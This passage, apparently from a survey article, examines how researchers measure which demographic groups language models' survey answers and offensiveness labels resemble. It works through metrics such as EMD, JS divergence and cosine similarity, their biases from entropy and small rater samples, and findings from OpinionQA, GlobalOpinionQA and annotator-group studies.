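Occhipinti and colleagues take this form from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. For the comment about the laws, the distances are:

men: |0 − 0| + |0.07 − 0.50| + |0.47 − 1| + |0.99 − 1| = 0.97

women: |0 − 0.50| + |0.07 − 0.50| + |0.47 − 0.75| + |0.99 − 0.75| = 1.45

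The similarities are 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76, for men and 1 − 1.45/4, or about 0.64, for women. The model's average rating is 0.97 points above both groups' averages, which accounts for its entire distance from the men. Its distance from the women is 0.48 points larger because its ratings also don't reflect how widely the women disagreed.

EMD therefore counts both a constant shift and a difference in spread. In this form, it treats every step on the scale as equally large, though people may not use the scale that way. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each answer a number and measures distances between those numbers, which would allow for unequal steps. EMD is not meaningful for unordered answers. For those, *Reward Model Perspectives* uses JS distance, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026)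 uses total variation.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers, u and v, as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. When applied to label distributions, it ignores the order of the labels, as JS does. Lai and colleagues instead use it to compare summaries of non-conformity scores, which measure how badly a person's labels fit the probabilities a model assigned. They summarize each annotator by the three quartiles of that person's scores, and they summarize the model in a similar way.

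Cosine similarity can hide large differences between such summaries. The lists (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) have a similarity of exactly 1, although every number in the second is three times as large. Adding a constant to every number changes the similarity, but sometimes only slightly. Adding 0.5 to each number in the first list gives (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), which still has a similarity of 0.96 to the original.

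For the example comment, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average rating | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exact-match rate | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| JS distance | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| EMD similarity | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity of distributions | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All four measures that use whole distributions put the model closer to the men, but with only four raters in each group, this is very weak evidence. If one of the women who chose 1 had chosen 3 instead, the EMD similarity for women would be 0.763, slightly above the men's 0.758.

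### Undecided models look close to divided groups

A score can favor one group even when the model's answers have nothing to do with the question. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, whatever the question is. One group splits 60/40 and another splits 90/10. The KL divergences are:

60/40 group: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.02 nats

90/10 group: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

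The model looks far closer to the first group, but only because that group is more divided. If its members had split 40/60 instead, with most preferring the other answer, the divergence would be the same.

The reverse divergence, KL(group ‖ model), shows what the score is measuring. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over K answers, it simplifies to

KL(group ‖ model) = ln K − H(group), with H(group) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

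H is the group's entropy, which is highest when its members are spread evenly over the answers. Ranking the groups by this divergence is the same as ranking them by entropy, regardless of which answers their members chose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real surveys.

The problem remains after switching to another distance. In the same example, the EMD similarities are 0.9 for the 60/40 group and 0.6 for the 90/10 group. The bias can reverse when the model is certain of one answer. If it picks the answer that most people in both groups prefer, its similarity is 0.6 to the 60/40 group and 0.9 to the 90/10 group.

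How much this matters depends on the model. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the entropy of models' answers as a share of the maximum. It averaged 0.92 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.27 for instruction-tuned models. Base models are therefore close to the undecided model in the example. Mode accuracy is a useful check because it depends only on which answer a model finds most probable, even if the other answers are almost as probable.

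### Groups with few raters look further away

The number of raters can also create a gap between groups that hold identical views. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and the other half 3, and a model gives each rating a probability of 0.5. The model matches the group perfectly, so the EMD similarity is 1 if a great many members rate the comment.

Now suppose only one member rates it. The group's recorded distribution puts everything on 2 or everything on 3. Either way, half of the model's probability has to move by one point, so the EMD is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. With more raters, the average score rises slowly:

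| Raters in the group | Average similarity for a perfect model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 0.961 |
| Very many | 1 |

Differences of this size are realistic. Alipour and colleagues report that the annotators in Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness data are 79 percent White and 13 percent Black. With 8.7 ratings per comment, that works out to about seven White raters and one Black rater. Even if both groups had exactly the views in this example, the model would score 0.96 for White annotators and 0.875 for Black annotators.

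Adding more comments doesn't remove the gap, because it is a bias rather than random noise. A small sample of raters can be closer to the model's distribution than the whole group is, but on average it is never closer. The bias is largest for models that spread their probability across ratings. If the model were instead certain of a rating of 2, its average similarity would be 0.875 with any number of raters, because a single rater would match it half the time and miss by one point half the time. Occhipinti and colleagues control for the bias by giving every group the same number of raters.

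### Reasonable measures can rank groups differently

Even without small samples or undecided models, two sensible measures can disagree about which group is closest. Suppose a model and two groups, each represented by its average rating, rate five comments as follows:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 | Comment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Group A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
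| Group B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Group A's ratings are always one point above the model's, so their correlation with the model's ratings is 1, compared with 0.64 for group B. But the model matches group B exactly on three of the five comments and never matches group A exactly. Weighted kappa is also higher for group B, at 0.64 compared with 0.53 for group A.

Which ranking is more useful depends on what the model is for. If a platform removes every comment rated 4 or higher, the constant shift matters because the model will leave up two comments that group A would remove. If moderators use the ratings only to decide which comments to review first, the shift is harmless because the model puts the comments in the same order as group A.

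Measures that compare distributions can also rank groups differently. Suppose a model always gives a rating of 3. Everyone in one group chooses 4, while in another group 40 percent choose 3 and 60 percent choose 1. The first group scores slightly higher on EMD similarity, 0.75 to 0.70, because its members are only one point away from the model's answer. The second group is much closer by JS distance, at 0.63 compared with the maximum of 1 for the first group, because some of its members gave the same answer as the model. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages the two distances with equal weight, which would rank the second group as closer here. A single combined score is convenient, but the ranking can then depend on the choice of weights.

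These disagreements also appear in real data. Williams and colleagues tried to make a small model answer the World Values Survey like particular groups, either by training it further on Reddit posts from each group or by describing the group in a prompt. Training generally matched the distribution of a group's answers to individual questions more closely than prompting did. But prompting was slightly better at reproducing how answers to different questions varied together across the groups, with a correlation of 0.16 to the real pattern, compared with 0.09 for training. Both correlations were very low, since two random halves of the survey respondents correlated at 0.999. A model can come fairly close to a group on each question and still combine opinions in ways that real groups don't.

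Alipour and colleagues blame some of the contradictory findings about which demographic groups models match on differences in how researchers measure alignment. Occhipinti and colleagues' results support this for base models. When they replaced EMD similarity with mode accuracy, most of the base models' gaps between groups nearly closed and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' results were more consistent across the two measures, and all of these models were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators under both.

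## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys can measure a group's views more reliably than most datasets of rated texts. Pollsters can put each question to thousands of people in a national survey, whereas a group's label distribution is mostly noise if only one or two of its members rate a comment. Surveys also have fixed answer options, so researchers can give a model the same question in the same words.

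### OpinionQA

The best-known comparison of this kind uses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of Pew Research Center polls on topics from abortion to automation. Because Pew records respondents' demographics, the researchers could calculate the distribution of answers within each of 60 groups of Americans, defined by attributes such as age, income, education, religion and political ideology.

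Santurkar and colleagues gave each model one question at a time, with lettered options, and derived its answer distribution from the next-token probabilities of the letters. They then used earth mover's distance (EMD) to calculate how similar this distribution was to each group's. A group's representativeness score is the average of these similarities over all the questions. Because EMD requires ordered options, they treated every question's options as ordered. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which reuses the dataset, adds Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't require an order and so allows a refusal to be counted as one of the answers.

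A model can get a high similarity score even if it gives every answer the same probability. Suppose that 10 percent of a group choose the lowest of four ordered answers, 20 percent the next, 40 percent the third and 30 percent the highest. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.25 has a similarity of 0.87 to this group, compared with 0.77 for a model that gives the third answer, the group's most common choice, a probability of 1.

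Models that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback generally scored lower against the US public as a whole than base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, often put nearly all of its probability on a single answer. A lower score could therefore mean that a model favored less typical answers, or only that it concentrated more of its probability on one answer.

Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Training on human feedback moved the answers toward those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All the models matched some groups poorly, such as widowed people and people aged 65 or over. The typical gap between a model and a group was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. It persisted when the prompt told the model which group to represent.

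### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues extended the method to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model, which Anthropic had tuned with human feedback and with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. They used JS distance to compare the model's answers with each country's.

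By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text was in English and most of the feedback came from North Americans. That is plausible, but they didn't train models on different data to check. They did vary the amount of feedback training and were surprised that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This is some evidence that the feedback was not the main cause.

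A model's answers can differ widely even from those of the country they match best. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. The United States is the closest of the three, but it still differs from the model by about 40 percentage points.

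The country averages may also cover different questions, since not every country's respondents answered all of them. If a country answered more of the questions on which the model matches every country poorly, its score would be lower for that reason alone. Comparing countries only on the questions they all answered would remove this problem.

Durmus and colleagues also tried to move the model's answers toward those of people in particular countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably work. Even in Russian, the answers were closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Asking how someone from Russia would respond worked better and made Russia the closest country on average.

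But the model's probabilities sometimes exaggerated how common an opinion was. About 31 percent of Russians, and almost the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when the prompt mentioned Russia. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5 percent.

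### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues questioned whether the models' answers depended much on the questions. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover basic facts about a person, such as sex, education, health insurance and income. Americans' answers divide almost evenly on some questions, such as the one about sex, but not on others. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

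A base model's answers had similar entropy on both kinds of question, and larger models gave more even answers to all of them. This suggested that something other than the content was determining the probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each model preferred the option labeled A. They rearranged the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer took its turn beside each letter, and calculated

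A-bias = average probability of the letter A − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. With two options, the bias is 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on the letters and 0.5 for one that always chooses A. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. It remained when the option labeled A was not listed first, so the letter itself had an effect.

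A model that favors option A regardless of what A stands for can appear to represent a population that it doesn't. Suppose it always gives A a probability of 0.8. If A is "male", the model seems to represent a population that is 80 percent male, but if the researchers swap the options, that population seems to be 80 percent female.

To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each answer's probability over all possible orders, or over a sample of them when there were too many. In the example, "male" and "female" would both average 0.5. After this adjustment, the real base models' answers had close to maximum entropy on every question, and model size no longer made a difference.

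The instruction-tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but most of these models were no closer to the census than base models. Instruction tuning clearly helped only among models with more than 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared every model with a uniform baseline, which gives all options the same probability. On average, all the models were closer to this baseline than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was nearer to the census than to the baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

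GPT-4 did not necessarily answer the other 19 questions at random. Suppose 95 percent of people answer no to a question and a model gives "no" a probability of 0.75. The KL divergence, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, is 0.23 nats from the model to the census and 0.13 nats from the model to the baseline. The model's answer would count as nearer to the baseline, even though the model favors the majority answer by three to one. By total variation distance, it would be nearer to the census (0.20) than to the baseline (0.25).

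Averaging over orders can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model would give "male" a probability of 0.75 if the letters had no effect, but the letter A multiplies the odds of the answer beside it by nine. The model then gives "male" a probability of 0.96 when it is option A and 0.25 when it is option B, for an average of 0.61. So a nearly even average may hide a preference when the letter bias is strong. The unadjusted answers are no more trustworthy, since they depend even more on the order.

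The census questions are also an odd test of a model's opinions, because a model has no sex, income or health insurance. Spreading its probability evenly across the answers is arguably the most sensible response. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' case would be much weaker if these questions were its only evidence.

### Alignment that tracks entropy

They therefore repeated the analysis on the surveys that OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use, with the original alignment scores. On every survey, models generally scored as closer to groups whose members' answers were more evenly spread. As the earlier example of the 60/40 and 90/10 groups showed, a model that spreads its answers evenly will produce this pattern whatever the groups believe.

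This explains the original findings about base models well. In the Pew data, people with low incomes gave the most even answers of any income group, as did moderates among ideological groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. People aged 65 or over gave the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people the least even of any marital status. So the groups that base models seemed to represent best and worst were the same ones that a model with no preferences would have matched best and worst.

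Santurkar and colleagues reported that their findings held up when they changed the order of the answer options. But that check can't rule out this explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link with entropy both before and after they randomized the order. Randomizing removed much of the apparent difference between models but left the ranking of the groups largely the same.

The explanation is less convincing for the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people after training on human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say only that this could be an artifact of order and letter biases. Also, before adjustment, three models' alignment with groups on the Pew questions did not track the groups' entropy. These models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, were pre-trained with more computing power than any others in that comparison, so one might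 expect later models to be exceptions too. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that after adjustment, alignment followed entropy for all the models and surveys they considered.

A link between the entropy of a group's answers and how closely a model matches them does not prove that the model has no preferences. Moderates' answers may be evenly spread because moderates hold a mixture of views, and a model might match them because it holds a similar mixture. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare the model with groups that are equally divided but lean in opposite directions. A model without preferences would be equally close to a group that splits 60/40 and one that splits 40/60, while a model that leans one way would be closer to one of them.

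The result for countries is also unsettled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link with entropy in the global surveys too, but they did not test the Anthropic model that produced the original ranking. On the democracy question, that model put nearly all its probability on one answer rather than spreading it across the options. Its closeness to the United States might reflect real similarity, the order of the options or something else.

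### Do newer models behave the same way?

Recent studies mostly report that models' answers vary too little. *Machine Bias* (2025) found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased and varied little on each topic. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 American survey respondents. The models' answers covered a narrower range of opinions than the respondents' answers did.

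Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models filled in questionnaires about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The median model's answers to a question had only about half the standard deviation of the real employees' answers (0.55 of the human value for performance questions and 0.47 for engagement questions), even though the prompt told the models to use the full scale.

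A model whose answers vary too little tends to fit divided groups worst. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, when the prompt told it which group to represent. As the entropy of people's answers rose, the model's answers differed significantly from those of more groups, and on the most divisive questions they differed from those of nearly all groups. In the census study, by contrast, the models had looked closest to groups with high entropy.

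The pattern that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over unchanged to current models, but the underlying problem remains because alignment scores still depend on how much a group's members agree with one another. When a model is nearly certain of its answers, scores tend to be higher for groups whose members mostly agree.

These studies did not repeat the census experiment, and low variance doesn't contradict its result. A model that always chooses option A has no variance in its answers, but averaging over every order of the options spreads those answers evenly among them. To show that current models are different, researchers would need to find answers whose content stays the same when the options are reordered.

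Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė have some indirect evidence that models' answers depend on the content of the questions. Some of their questions had reversed wording, so that agreeing with one meant the opposite of agreeing with the others. All 31 models they checked tended to reverse their answers to these questions, which a model that merely favored certain points on the scale would not do. But these models typed numbers from a rating scale, so the result is only weak evidence about how models choose among lettered options.

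*Machine Bias* found that the direction of a model's bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. If so, the group that ranks closest to the model will depend on which topics the survey includes, and asking many questions about a few topics won't solve the problem. Researchers could check this by ranking the groups on half of the topics and seeing whether the other half give the same ranking.

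*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) is one of the few recent studies to compare models' stated values with those of many demographic groups. It uses the European Social Survey and reweights respondents to estimate how much of the difference between countries comes from their demographic makeup. People who spend the most time online were among the best represented, as expected if models match whoever wrote their training data. But people who spend the least time online were also among the best represented, which does not fit that explanation well. The study describes some of the differences between groups as small. Further analysis could check whether answers within the most and least online groups are unusually evenly spread across the options or unusually similar.

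Other recent studies test whether models can predict people's answers from a profile. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did markedly worse for people over 75, rural residents and people with low incomes. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found weaknesses in subgroup results and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. Both studies tested imitation rather than default alignment, but a model's default answers may be just as sensitive to wording.

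According to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), prompt changes that bring a model's answers closer to those of individual respondents can make the overall distribution of answers fit the survey worse.

Ahnert and colleagues deal with part of the problem by giving each score a floor and a ceiling. They get the floor by shuffling the real respondents' answers. The ceiling for predicting individuals comes from statistical models trained on the survey, and the ceiling for matching groups comes from repeated samples of a third of the respondents. These limits make a language model's score much easier to interpret.

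Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to the opinions people encounter when they use a model. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test from the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning argument in 80 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases and only the left-leaning side in the rest. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

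These chatbots don't respond at random, so the census result can't fully explain how current models answer. But a political leaning does not identify a demographic group, since every large group contains people on both sides. It is also unclear how to score an answer that presents both sides. If researchers force the model to choose a lettered option, they measure a response that its users may never see.

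### Do the answers fit together?

All of these comparisons take one question at a time. Williams and colleagues point out that a model could reproduce the level of support for each of two policies but not the tendency of people who favor one to oppose the other. They tested whether models reproduce the correlations between questions in addition to the answers to each.

One study used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. It made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini answer like each group, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of the model, each trained on Reddit posts from one group. The study drew 500 answers to each question for every group.

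To compare the correlations, they calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order. For every pair of questions, they then measured whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. This gave one list of correlations for the survey and one for each method. Finally, they correlated the lists with each other.

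A small example shows why this can disagree with the usual scores. Suppose three groups have these average answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of family, survey | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Importance of family, model | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Respect for authority, survey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Respect for authority, model | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

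The model's answers are never more than 0.15 away from the survey results. But in the survey, groups that value family more also respect authority more, with a correlation of 1, while in the model's answers the correlation is −1.

The low figures given earlier, 0.16 for prompting and 0.09 for training, come from this comparison. When Williams and colleagues shuffled each question's averages among the groups, the figure was about 0, so both methods captured some of the differences between groups. Noise in the survey can't explain the low figures, since two random halves of the real respondents matched almost perfectly.

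Grouping the questions into 12 broad topics widened the gap between the methods, and prompting scored 0.24 while training scored −0.02. On individual questions, by contrast, training usually gave the better match. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate version for each group may let the versions diverge, while prompting draws every group's answers from one shared model, but they did not test this explanation.

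The two methods also distorted disagreement within groups in opposite ways. Before any prompting or training, the model's answers varied less than people's. Describing a group in the prompt reduced the variation further, often to a single stereotyped answer, while training increased it, often beyond the real group's. Reporting only the average distance from each group would hide this difference.

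Williams and colleagues compare more than 15,000 pairs of questions, but each correlation is calculated from only ten group averages. The groups also overlap, since an American liberal man belongs to three of them. A different choice of groups could change the pattern considerably. The test also doesn't apply to default alignment, because a model that isn't imitating anyone gives only one set of answers, with no groups to compare.

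The correlations also describe groups rather than individuals. Countries where religion matters more might have larger families on average, even if religious people within each country don't have larger families than non-religious people there. Williams and colleagues sampled every answer separately, so they had no simulated individuals whose answers they could compare across questions. They suggest that later studies could have the model take its earlier answers into account when answering each new question.

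### An audit of models as survey respondents

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models complete whole questionnaires. Their human data come from 263 employees in Lithuania who, in March and April 2020, answered 68 questions about attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance. The researchers picked 100 of these employees and gave each model an 11-item profile of each one, including gender, age, education, role and type of employer. The model then answered all 68 questions as that person.

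They used methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to compare the simulated people with the real ones. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts:

- how closely the distribution of answers to each question matches (25 percent of the score)
- how closely the correlations between questions match (25 percent)
- whether answers to related questions are about as consistent as people's are (20 percent)
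- whether the data reproduce the finding that attitudes to change affect performance through engagement (20 percent)
- whether differences between demographic groups match (10 percent)

The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 against the full sample, which is about the most that a perfect simulation could achieve. A Gaussian copula scored 0.82. This statistical model reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers vary together, without using the meaning of the questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the other 163 employees, so it used no data from the 100 people it simulated.

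Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take this result as evidence that language models add little to what simple statistics can provide. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copula learned from 163 people's actual answers while the language models saw only profiles. A researcher with no survey data could not fit a copula. The ranking also depends on the weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to group differences and to the link through engagement, the best language model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70. But the copula is a serious alternative to a language model for anyone who already has a survey and wants more respondents like the ones in it.

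The simulated people were too moderate and too consistent. They chose the middle of the scale more often than real employees did and the ends less often. They also blurred distinctions that people make, such as the one between doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. By a standard test, two-thirds of the pairs of related scales in the models' data were too similar to count as separate, compared with a third in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may turn a profile into a general type, such as a hardworking person, and then answer every question to fit that type.

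This excess consistency can create false findings. The effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 in the human data but 0.42 for the median model. The models' combined answers also showed a significant effect in four of seven similar chains of cause and effect for which the human data showed none.

The simulated data were also of little use for prediction. A formula for predicting performance from attitudes and engagement explained 28 percent of the variation in real people's performance when the researchers fitted it to other real people. When they fitted it to a model's simulated people, it did worse on average than guessing the mean for everyone, although four models' data did about as well as the human data. Averaging all 37 models' answers for each person gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because it removed most of the differences between people.

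The models did better on demographic differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one item in a profile and ran the model again. Changing the person's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, compared with a real difference of 0.46. The shift was almost always in the right direction. For education, the shift was 0.33 and the real difference 0.44, though only 15 people in the sample had no more than a secondary education. Changing the person's gender moved the answers by just 0.06, and the survey found no significant gender differences.

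A model can get the difference between two groups' survey answers roughly right while misrepresenting the answers within each group. So if its answers move in the right direction when the demographic profile in the prompt changes, that doesn't show that the model reproduces either group's distribution of answers.

The audit covers one small sample from one country, three-quarters of it women, during a pandemic lockdown. Its questions are about work rather than politics or offensive language. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as running the same model again did.

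Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also calculated each model's score separately within demographic groups, which comes close to measuring which group a model represents best. For the median model, the largest gap between groups was 0.044 for age, 0.047 for gender and 0.061 for education. The uncertainty interval around a model's overall score was 0.042 wide on average, and the group scores are less certain because they are based on fewer people. Only 23 of the 100 simulated employees were men, so a gap of 0.047 between men and women is weak evidence that a model represents one better than the other.

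## Comparing model labels with those of annotator groups

A model that rates comments for offensiveness does the same task as the annotators it might replace, so researchers can compare its labels with theirs directly. Studies that do this have reached conflicting conclusions about which groups models match best. Much of this disagreement comes from differences too small to measure, or from groups with very few raters.

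### Three studies that seem to disagree

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In one task, 484 volunteers judged whether 300 texts from the Dynahate dataset were hate speech. Santy and colleagues averaged each demographic group's labels for each text and correlated these averages with GPT-4's labels.

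The correlation was 0.39 for Asian annotators, 0.38 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The three groups are effectively tied, since a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05 with 300 texts. Santy and colleagues didn't test the differences, and they concluded that datasets and models mostly match Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Alipour and colleagues, however, summarize the result as showing that models align best with Asian Americans. In a second task, rating how socially acceptable various actions are, GPT-4's correlation was 0.70 for White annotators, 0.63 for Asian annotators and 0.57 for Black annotators.

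The ranking also depended on the model. Santy and colleagues compared the same volunteers' labels with the outputs of two commercial tools for detecting abusive text. Rewire API had a correlation of 0.56 with White annotators and 0.36 with Black annotators, while Perspective API had 0.29 and 0.32.

*Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings from four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with those of the annotators in POPQUORN, the dataset that Pei and Jurgens built. The models rated comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness. Their ratings correlated more strongly with White people's average ratings than with those of Black or Asian people, and slightly more strongly with women's than with men's.

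The gender result for offensiveness mostly disappeared in the published version of the study. That version, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2025), covers nine models and measures the absolute difference between a model's rating and a group's average instead of correlation. On offensiveness, only one model, FLAN-UL2, was significantly closer to women's ratings, by 0.046 points on the five-point scale. On politeness, five of the nine models were closer to women's ratings, but never by more than 0.065 points.

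The racial gap was larger but varied by model. On offensiveness, GPT-4 was 0.222 points further from Black annotators than from White annotators, and GPT-3.5 was 0.319 points further. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed no significant gap, and Tulu 2 7B was slightly closer to Black annotators. Sun and colleagues write that all nine models were closer to White annotators on both tasks, but their regression supports this only for politeness.

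In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same dataset. They measured how far each model's rating was from individual annotators' ratings, using three randomly chosen ratings for each text. On offensiveness, GPT-4o was 0.22 points further from Black annotators than from White annotators, and Claude was 0.19 points further. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15 points. Gender had no significant effect on either task.

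The two studies of POPQUORN have more similar results for women than their conclusions suggest. On politeness, Sun and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 was 0.065 points closer to women, and Schäfer and colleagues estimated 0.05 points for both of their models. Only the first estimate is statistically significant. Schäfer and colleagues accounted for some annotators being hard to match whatever their gender, which makes a group difference less likely to reach significance. Sun and colleagues accounted only for differences between texts.

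Schäfer and colleagues also found an age effect of 0.01 points per year on offensiveness. Between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, that adds up to about 0.4 points, roughly twice the racial gap, though the yearly figure is rounded and the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Their largest effect was on politeness, where the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who hadn't finished high school than from other education groups. This result is much less trustworthy because only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from people who hadn't finished high school. All the demographic attributes together explained little of the distance between models and annotators.

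### The same models on five datasets

To find out which gaps hold in more than one dataset, Alipour and colleagues ran the same models on five, with 219,359 annotations in total. Besides POPQUORN and the hate-speech labels from *NLPositionality*, they used:

- Annotators with Attitudes, 626 posts that may be offensive to Black people
- the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 39,263 online comments
- the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 44,232 online posts

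The version published in 2025 adds an open-weight model, Solar 10.7B, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each text, Alipour and colleagues averaged the labels from each group, rounded the result to a valid label, and correlated these labels with the model's. GPT-4o mini had these correlations:

| Dataset | Men | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
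| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| NLPositionality | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| POPQUORN | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

They checked each difference between groups in two ways. Steiger's test compares two correlations that share a variable, in this case the model's labels:

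Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2s)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two correlations after the standard transformation z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], and n is the number of texts. The term s measures how closely the two estimates vary together. If the groups' labels are similar, s is high, and even a small difference between the correlations can be significant. Alipour and colleagues also bootstrapped each difference by redrawing the annotations at random 1,000 times, recalculating the difference each time, and taking the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

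The gender gap was inconsistent across datasets. In three of them, the interval for the difference between men and women included zero. In the two largest, Alipour and colleagues found small but clear gaps in opposite directions. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.01 to 0.04 higher for women in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and 0.02 to 0.03 higher for men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Similarly, the model was closer to Hispanic than to White annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but closer to White annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

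Only the gap between White and Black annotators had the same sign in all five datasets, with intervals that excluded zero for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini. For GPT-4o mini, the interval was 0.04 to 0.09 in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and 0.19 to 0.29 in POPQUORN.

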